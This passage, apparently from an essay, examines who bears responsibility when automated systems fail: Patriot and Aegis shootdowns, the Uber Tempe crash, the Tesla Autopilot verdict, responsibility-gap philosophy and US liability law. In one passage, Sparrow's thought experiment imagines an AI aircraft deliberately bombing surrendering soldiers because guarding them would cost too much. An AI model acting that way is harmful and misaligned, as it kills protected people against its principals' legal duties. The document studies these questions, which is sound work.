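4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31.

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one in 200 of the same classifier's alarms would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board noted that a largely automatic system with operators who trusted it would suit heavy missile attacks. The crews' training was therefore reasonable for that kind of war, but somebody needed to tell them that an alarm was much less likely to be right in this one.

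The board named three shortfalls. The Mode 4 IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board remained "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's software, displays and operating procedures were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator control, although it judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles.

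Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory began with a general's complaint that Patriot operators lacked vigilance and trusted the automation absolutely, and they traced the problem back over two decades. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) starts with the designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to the crews without testing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. The Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it, and it put inexperienced people in key posts after training them mostly in routine drills. The Army's own board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

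Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, and the evidence supports him. But he assigns responsibility to so many designers, testers, trainers and commanders that it would be hard to hold any of them accountable. A narrower inquiry could have focused on who received the test results on misclassification and who decided that crews didn't need them.

*Machine Failing* places more responsibility on the maker, Raytheon, and on the Pentagon officials who bought the system. They used a "waterfall" process, in which engineers set the requirements first and soldiers try the product near the end, when changing the design is expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Involving soldiers earlier might well have produced better screens, but it would not have been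 enough to fix the IFF, because exercises had already exposed that problem and had not led to a fix.

### A climbing airliner aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked and helped to classify aircraft, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar screen.

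The official investigation put most of the blame on human error under stress. Investigators described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread whatever doesn't fit. *Machine Failing* gives more weight to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he pushed without success for an indicator showing the change in altitude.

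The crew may also have asked about the wrong aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed how this could have happened. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner as track 4474. Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis automatically merged the two tracks under 4131. It then gave 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, without alerting the crew to the change. When someone on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, the answer would have described a plane that really was descending.

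If Dotterway is right, the data were accurate, but a numbering error led the crew to attach them to the wrong aircraft. Other explanations remain possible, including that somebody read the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude. An indicator of rising or falling altitude would have helped with that misreading, but it could have made the numbering error more convincing by clearly showing the other plane's descent.

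The Vincennes and the Sides both broadcast warnings, but the airliner's captain probably never heard them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* notes that he had taken off only seven minutes earlier and was probably listening to air traffic controllers rather than the distress frequencies. Even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have known they were for him. His silence, like the Tornado's, was therefore weak evidence of hostility, because neither crew knew whether the other side could receive its calls or reply.

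The Navy did not punish Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The official report on the shootdown mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the main Aegis contractor. Counting names is a crude way to judge the inquiry's focus, because any inquiry into a ship's actions will discuss its captain. But investigators who wanted to look beyond Rogers could have started with the testing of Aegis. GAO had finished its interviews about that testing before the shootdown, and three weeks after the shootdown it released a report listing serious limits to the tests. In some of them, crews could work out roughly when and from where the mock attack would come.

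### USS Gettysburg and its missing information

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was operating with, USS Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed a second jet. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. Commanders had a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. But Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos*, an account of the Navy's command investigation, that they saw the danger too late for the warning to help.

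The Vincennes crew misunderstood sensors that were working, while the Gettysburg's crew had poorer information and may not have known how poor it was. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage to land a helicopter shortly before firing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar, and the ship's identification systems reportedly broke down 11 times a day on average. Reports of these faults did not clearly show the decision-makers which sensors and data links were working, and crews relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

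An officer deciding whether to fire can doubt a blank or strange display only if someone has said that it might be wrong. Responsibility for the Gettysburg shootdown therefore depends partly on who knew about each fault and whose job it was to pass that knowledge on. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigation found many contributing problems, some of them systemic. An inquiry therefore has to ask both whether the officer's decision to fire was reasonable given the information available and why better information was missing.

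In 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Armed forces use AI to help choose targets, but that alone is no reason to attribute a particular strike to AI. People can enter the wrong coordinates or rely on old information even when no AI is involved. An inquiry has to trace how a building got on the target list, whether software recommended it, and what the people who approved it checked. If software did recommend a school, the inquiry would then have to establish whether the reviewers had the time and evidence to reject it.

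### What human approval prevented

In both Patriot shootdowns, the system could fire only after a person acted, but this check failed for different reasons. In one shootdown, the lieutenant knew that she was ordering a shot but lacked the information to see that it was wrong. In the other, the tactical director did not realise that the order would fire anything.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis on the Tornado, uses a safety model that helps to explain this. In the model, a person can control a process only with a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening and a correct understanding of how the process works. The lieutenant had poor feedback, and the director misunderstood what the system would do. The crew of the Vincennes had feedback that was hard to use, and the Gettysburg's crew had feedback with gaps that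 nobody had properly explained. All of them had a way to act, which is the only one of the four conditions that requiring human approval secures by itself.

Scharre argues that people still prevented something worse. They could stop the Patriots once it was clear that the systems were misidentifying aircraft, whereas a fully autonomous system might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. The conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, and Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. This is a plausible argument for keeping people able to intervene, though nobody can know how many aircraft an autonomous Patriot would have hit.

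However, the people who limited the damage were mostly commanders, who changed the rules between engagements. Their first change, putting launchers on standby, left the automatic mode in place and did not save White. After his death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get such approval when a ballistic missile is coming. The Patriots did not fire again during the war, at friendly aircraft or anything else. If Iraq had launched another missile, the new rule might have stopped them from firing at it in time.

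## Does blame fall on the people who had control?

It can seem unfair to blame someone, such as the Patriot tactical director, for a result they did not intend and barely understood. Some philosophers and social scientists argue that this is because nobody has enough control over certain machines to deserve blame for what the machines do. Others argue that designers or managers often had control, but people blame the operator instead.

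### When nobody has enough control

Andreas Matthias was working as a computer programmer when he described what he called a "responsibility gap". Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's manual tells the operator what it will do, which gives the operator control. The operator is therefore responsible while the machine works as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.
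3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Under the traditional rule, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. The maker could not have foreseen that particular delay, and the building's owner did nothing wrong.

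The argument is weaker if responsibility requires only that someone could have foreseen the risk. The contractor at the invented base can't predict which drone the classifier will miss, but can measure that it misses about 16% of them. Anyone who installs it without a second means of detection has accepted that risk. Matthias himself allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Many military failures also involve no machine learning, such as the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, which came from fixed arithmetic.

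Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues:

1. In a just war, someone must be responsible for each death, especially the death of a civilian.
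2. The more a weapon acts on its own reasoning, the less responsible its designers and the officer who sent it are for what it does.
3. The weapon can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. If a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody is therefore responsible.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow objects to making the officer answer for the weapon, because officers would then sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they could not control. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes this objection.

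Sparrow's conclusion covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He thinks that existing missiles that guide themselves to a target raise no new ethical question, and that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for now. He expects armed forces to drop that requirement as battles speed up. But even if no person approves the shot, a gun that fires at whatever scores above 60 has no reasons of its own, so the people who set the threshold and switched the gun on remain responsible.

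His argument is also about wrongful engagements, not misses. He bases the first premise on respect for the people an army kills, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. When a hostile drone gets through, the people who launched it are responsible for the deaths. There may still be nobody to blame for failing to stop it, but that is a different complaint.

Matthias's argument can cover both errors. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an expert. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias thinks they can't fairly be blamed for them if everyone knows the program's limits. That seems right, but because the designers chose the trade-off and could defend it, not because they lacked control. A contractor who chose the alarm threshold at the base may or may not be able to defend that choice.

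### When the operator takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited power to control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator is blamed and the technology keeps its reputation.

Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. Other valves needed for backup cooling were closed because of a mistake two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

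Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that the operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and that managers had known about the blockages for weeks without shutting the reactor down.

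Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the nose was soon so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose enough for the readings to become valid again, the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

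Elish argues that "human error" usually means an operator's error and seldom a designer's, though she doesn't claim that the operators in either accident were blameless. Regulation can reinforce this pattern. Under US rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's.

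Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians' screens indicated that no dose had been delivered, so only a patient's complaint of pain could alert them to an overdose. The public also learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act.

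That description fits most failures of a supervised weapon, yet the Army punished no one for the Patriot shootdowns. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. They also concern public perceptions more than legal penalties, and the two can differ.

### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise the software that was driving. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

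| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
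| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software holds off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered them.

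Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not if it would just make the impact less severe. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

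Removing the delay alone might have achieved little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By the same calculation, immediate full braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18. Most of the opportunity to prevent or soften the crash passed in the four seconds before the software recognised an emergency. Volvo's system might have done much better. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

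Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB said her personal phone was in the console.

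She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the severity of the collision. In a test at the site, a police officer could see a person in similar clothing from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken more than nine seconds to cover. The officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and looking for someone, so an ordinary driver would have had less warning, but nothing blocked the view.

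Uber had made operators more likely to stop watching. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who did check caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

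The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Under its rules, the agency does not assign blame, but readers can easily see a ranking of blame in a report that calls one person's conduct the cause and a company's conduct a contributing factor.

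### One conviction

In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor gave no reasons. The case had gone to another county because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In KPBS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says the decision did not put the company's conduct beyond criticism. Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers. Herzberg's family had settled with Uber soon after the crash, so no jury weighed the company's part in her death against the operator's.

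Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

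Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Elish's term describes someone with limited control, but Vasquez could have braked at any moment and had several seconds to do so. She also broke a rule whose purpose was obvious. The outcome of the criminal case does fit the term. Uber's managers decided how many people would watch the road, whether anyone would check on them and which emergency brakes would work, but none of the managers faced charges.

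Blaming Uber more wouldn't require blaming Vasquez less. If two people each leave a gate unlocked, neither is less at fault because the other did it too. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a machine that nearly always works. That makes her lapse easier to understand, but it counts more heavily against Uber, which could predict such lapses and so had a duty to prepare for them.

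### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide fault in a way that a criminal verdict can't. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

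In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punishment, despite its minority share of the fault. The jury decided that Autopilot's design and the way Tesla released it had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims' side.

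The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Benavides's estate and Angulo respond that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car.

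The Tesla verdict shows that a distracted driver doesn't always take all the blame. Its contrast with the Vasquez case is weak evidence that civil courts are generally harder on makers than prosecutors are, because McGee was a customer who had heard Tesla's marketing, while Vasquez was a trained employee whose job was to supervise a prototype. The 33% is the jury's judgement about fault, whereas the ResQu model is meant to measure how much the software shaped the outcome.

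### How observers judge a shared failure

Jurors and boards of inquiry are outsiders, and experiments suggest that outsiders judge in predictable ways. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

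Both the software and the operator failed in Tempe, so the experiment's results suggest that the public would judge the software leniently. Both also fail at the base when the classifier misses a drone and the operator, who should have been watching the video, misses it too, or when the classifier flags a police drone and the operator approves the shot. In each case the operator's mistake may draw attention away from the classifier's. But participants in the experiment read short descriptions, and a jury that hears detailed evidence about a design may judge it more harshly.

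In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had people work in pairs, with an actor making decisions using an automated aid while an observer only watched. The study used two aids, one more capable than the other. Actors and observers largely agreed about how good the aid was and how much the actor contributed. But when things went wrong, actors tended to blame the aid's characteristics rather than their own limitations, while observers didn't allow enough for the aid's capability.

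Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame people who were right to trust a machine. The shift supervisor at the cheese factory may have done this when he held an operator fully responsible for believing an alarm that was almost always true. At the base, an investigator who knows that a drone got through will find it hard to see how reasonable it was, at ten past two, to believe an empty screen. It would help to tell the investigator how often the classifier had been right, and Douer and Meyer recommend giving such figures to both users and observers. The operator's own account also needs checking, because people are biased in their own favour when they judge their own actions.

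### Four gaps instead of one

Asking only whom to blame leaves out other failures of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four separate gaps, and argue that organisations and laws can cause them, not only learning machines.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The drone gets through although everyone took proper care |
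| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened to the people affected | The operator can't tell a widow why the classifier gave the drone a score of 55 |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The base can't explain a shooting to the town because the contractor keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody has the job of warning the operator that fog has blinded the camera |

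The Tempe crash left no culpability gap, since Vasquez, the operator, was clearly at fault. The failure of active responsibility was much more serious, and convicting her five years later did nothing to fix it. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

Missed threats are especially likely to begin with a gap in active responsibility, because a duty that nobody carries out goes unnoticed until a threat arrives. Gaps in moral and public accountability become more pressing after a wrongful engagement, because people outside the armed forces will usually demand an explanation.

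### Agreeing to answer in advance

An agreement might settle who is responsible when control can't. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person who accepts a prestigious office should also accept responsibility for what an autonomous machine later does, even without any other causal link to its actions. The base commander would accept responsibility for what the gun does in return for rank and respect.

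This meets Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, at least in part, because the commander has consented. Everyone also knows beforehand whom to ask. But a promise to answer for something can't make a person guilty of it, just as agreeing to pay for windows a child breaks doesn't make a parent guilty of breaking them. The proposal works well for deciding who should explain, pay compensation or resign, but less well for assigning moral blame. Extending it to junior staff would also be unfair. A 22-year-old lieutenant posted to a Patriot battery has gained little prestige and had little chance to refuse.

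Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion because the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility. Officers answer for subordinates they can't fully control, so they could answer for machines in a similar way. But a soldier who commits a crime against orders can be punished even if the officer did everything right, whereas nobody can be punished for what a machine does if the officer is blameless.

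### Gaps that institutions create

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap from military AI comes from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice. Commanders can delegate a task to a machine, but they remain responsible for deciding to use it. They shouldn't use a system in a setting where they can't predict its behavior well enough. A ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent collision happens still answers for the ship, and Filler sees no reason to treat software differently.

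Uber's behaviour after the crash supports this view. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It had changed the frequency of its radars so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's. It had also removed the braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. Uber made these changes without first having to solve a philosophical problem. Matthias has also come to emphasise institutions. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling large companies and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

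"Any" is still too strong. A commander may test a classifier thoroughly, staff the control room properly and still lose a soldier to a drone that looked like a bird. Calling the commander's choices negligent merely because the soldier died would repeat the mistake observers made in Douer and Meyer's experiment. Filler's claim is more convincing as a reason to investigate managers and commanders before concluding that nobody was at fault.

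### Gaps that people might tolerate

Societies already live with some harms that are no one's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the cost through taxes or insurance. Sparrow also accepts that wars will include accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

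When nobody is to blame, a missed threat seems easier to tolerate than a wrongful engagement. The classifier's errors put soldiers at a base at some risk, but without it more drones would probably get through. A farmer injured by falling debris may have gained nothing from the gun and never agreed to live near it. Compensation without proof of fault would help the farmer, but relatives of someone the gun killed may also want a person to explain the decision to fire. With a miss, the greater danger is that a headquarters that refused to pay for a better radar could avoid blame by calling the miss nobody's fault.

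## Who is legally answerable for a miss, and who for a wrongful attack?

A soldier can be punished for carelessly letting a hostile drone through, but carelessness is not enough to convict a soldier of a war crime for shooting down a civilian, although the soldier's own army can still impose discipline. The law also lets different people sue over the two failures.

To compare a miss with a wrongful attack, suppose the invented base belongs to the United States and stands in an allied country during an armed conflict. On the night of the dirty lens, no alert appears, and the hostile drone now kills two sleeping soldiers instead of destroying an aircraft. On another night, an object scores 72 and the operator approves the shot, which kills a civilian from the town who was flying a microlight aircraft.

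### Neglect of duty

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a particular duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Dereliction is an offence even if nobody was hurt, though a death raises the maximum sentence. Someone who tried hard but failed for lack of ability is not guilty.

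The maintainer who skipped the weekly cleaning to go home early has almost no defence. The operator has a better one, because a careful operator with four bases to watch and no alert might also have been looking at a different screen. To charge the base commander, a prosecutor would need an order or regulation that required more operators, and a commander who had asked for more and been refused would have a good defence. If fog had blocked the camera's view and nobody had a duty to warn the operator, no one could be convicted of failing to give that warning.

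A superior can also act without a trial. A reprimand can end a career, as it did for two of USS Stark's officers, and a superior who loses confidence in a commander can relieve them of command. Relief is an administrative step that needs no proof of an offence, so a commander who broke no rule can be relieved for running the watch badly or, just as easily, for being unlucky.

### Why the soldiers' families cannot sue the Army

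The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. It excludes claims that arise abroad or from combatant activities in wartime. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added a broader exclusion for any injury "incident to" military service. All three exclusions would bar claims by the families of the two soldiers.

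The Court has given three reasons for the Feres doctrine: the government's relationship with its forces is distinctively federal, injured soldiers and their families receive statutory benefits, and lawsuits would draw judges into military decisions and weaken discipline. The last reason applies fairly well to the base, since a judge would have to examine whether one operator could reasonably watch four sites.

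The Feres doctrine fits other cases badly. In 2021 a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, drove into Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck and killed him as he rode home for lunch. The lower courts dismissed his widow's claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that an off-duty lunch was not incident to service. His narrower reading would not help the families of soldiers killed in their barracks by an enemy drone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, agreed that Feres was hard to justify but left any change to Congress. Congress has considered narrowing the doctrine several times, but in 2019 it settled for a separate payment scheme for some medical malpractice claims. The doctrine was still in force in August 2026, when *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years*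 (Scacchi and Levine, 2026), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, criticised it.

### When the contractor can be sued

The families might try the contractor instead. The contractor's main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. Under *Boyle*, a supplier of military equipment escapes liability for a defective design if:

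1. the government signed off on detailed specifications;
2. the finished product matched them; and
3. the supplier told the government what risks came with building it that way.

Liability for the classifier depends largely on who chose the alarm threshold. If the Pentagon had specified 60 after hearing how many drones the system would then miss, a suit over the threshold would fail. At the invented base, the contractor chose it. If the contract asked only for a system that detects small drones, the case resembles an example the Court used in *Boyle* to mark the limits of the government contractor defence, in which a contract specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet both that requirement and a state's safety rules, so it normally has to do so. The defence would also be weak if the contractor sold the classifier unchanged to airports.

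Machine learning may make the government contractor defence harder to use. The government can approve a threshold or a minimum detection rate, but it can hardly specify what score a trained classifier will give a particular dark blob. A contractor might therefore struggle to show that the government had approved the feature that failed.

The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) applied similar reasoning to services in a war zone. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a contractor, Fluor, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. The Army mainly blamed Fluor, whose supervisors had "a poor understanding" of who was responsible for watching him. A lower court had dismissed an injured soldier's suit, holding that federal law blocks such claims when they arise from combat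 activities. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct in question.

The ruling did not decide whether Fluor was liable. Under it, though, the soldiers' families could probably sue the maintainer's employer over the dirty lens if that employer was a private company whose contract required weekly cleaning. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, and that a jury would end up judging wartime policy. The maintenance company would likewise point to the operator with four bases to watch. Even if a jury agreed that the Army was mostly at fault, Feres would prevent the families from collecting anything from the Army.

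### Secret evidence

Families of the sailors who died aboard USS Stark, joined by the ship's captain, sued the makers of its defences. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), they claimed that the Phalanx gun was defective and that General Dynamics had deceived the Pentagon about its reliability. The suit met a different obstacle when the Navy secretary invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court even when it is not being sued.

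In a related suit, *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit said a family would have to prove what the ship's weapons were supposed to do, whether the crew tried to use them, and whether they failed because of the makers' negligence. That proof required classified data, so the court upheld the dismissal. The classified data included the false alarm rates of the ship's radars. A family suing over the classifier would need the same kind of figure, because they couldn't show that a threshold of 60 was careless without knowing how many drones and birds score above and below it.

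The Stark families might have lost even without the privilege. In another of the suits, the Fifth Circuit (1992) listed the four main causes that the Navy's investigation found. All four concerned the conduct of the captain and crew, not the manufacture of the weapons. But the Navy was investigating its own ship, and the privilege prevented a court from testing its conclusions against the makers' data.

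Iraq paid more than $27 million for the deaths of the sailors on the Stark. The incident involved both a wrongful attack by Iraq, which fired two missiles, and a miss by the Stark, but the families received compensation only for the attack.

### Could a miss breach a duty to civilians?

Suppose the drone flies past the barracks and hits a house in the town. International humanitarian law, which regulates how wars are fought, mostly restricts attackers, but it also imposes duties on defenders. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though its ally may have.

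Under this rule, a military is easier to criticise for operating a base beside a town without a warning siren than for missing one drone, because its duty is to take precautions, not to guarantee that they work.

Human rights law may add a duty to act on warnings. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life because its authorities had fairly specific information about a planned attack and did too little to prevent the 2004 school siege in Beslan. A state that ignored a radar contact heading for the town would be in a similar position, although lawyers dispute how far this duty applies during active fighting. If the radar showed nothing, a breach would be much harder to prove, unless the state knew that its sensors had a blind spot and had left the town exposed.

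### The state's responsibility for the microlight

A state is responsible under international law for conduct attributable to it that breaches one of its obligations. Attribution should not be a serious problem here, although Mako argues in his article for the Lieber Institute that it becomes difficult when an autonomous system behaves unpredictably. American soldiers installed the gun, switched it on and approved the shot, and a state answers for what its soldiers do on duty even if they disobey orders. If the operator had been on the loop and had not intervened, the soldiers who chose that setting would still have been acting for the United States.

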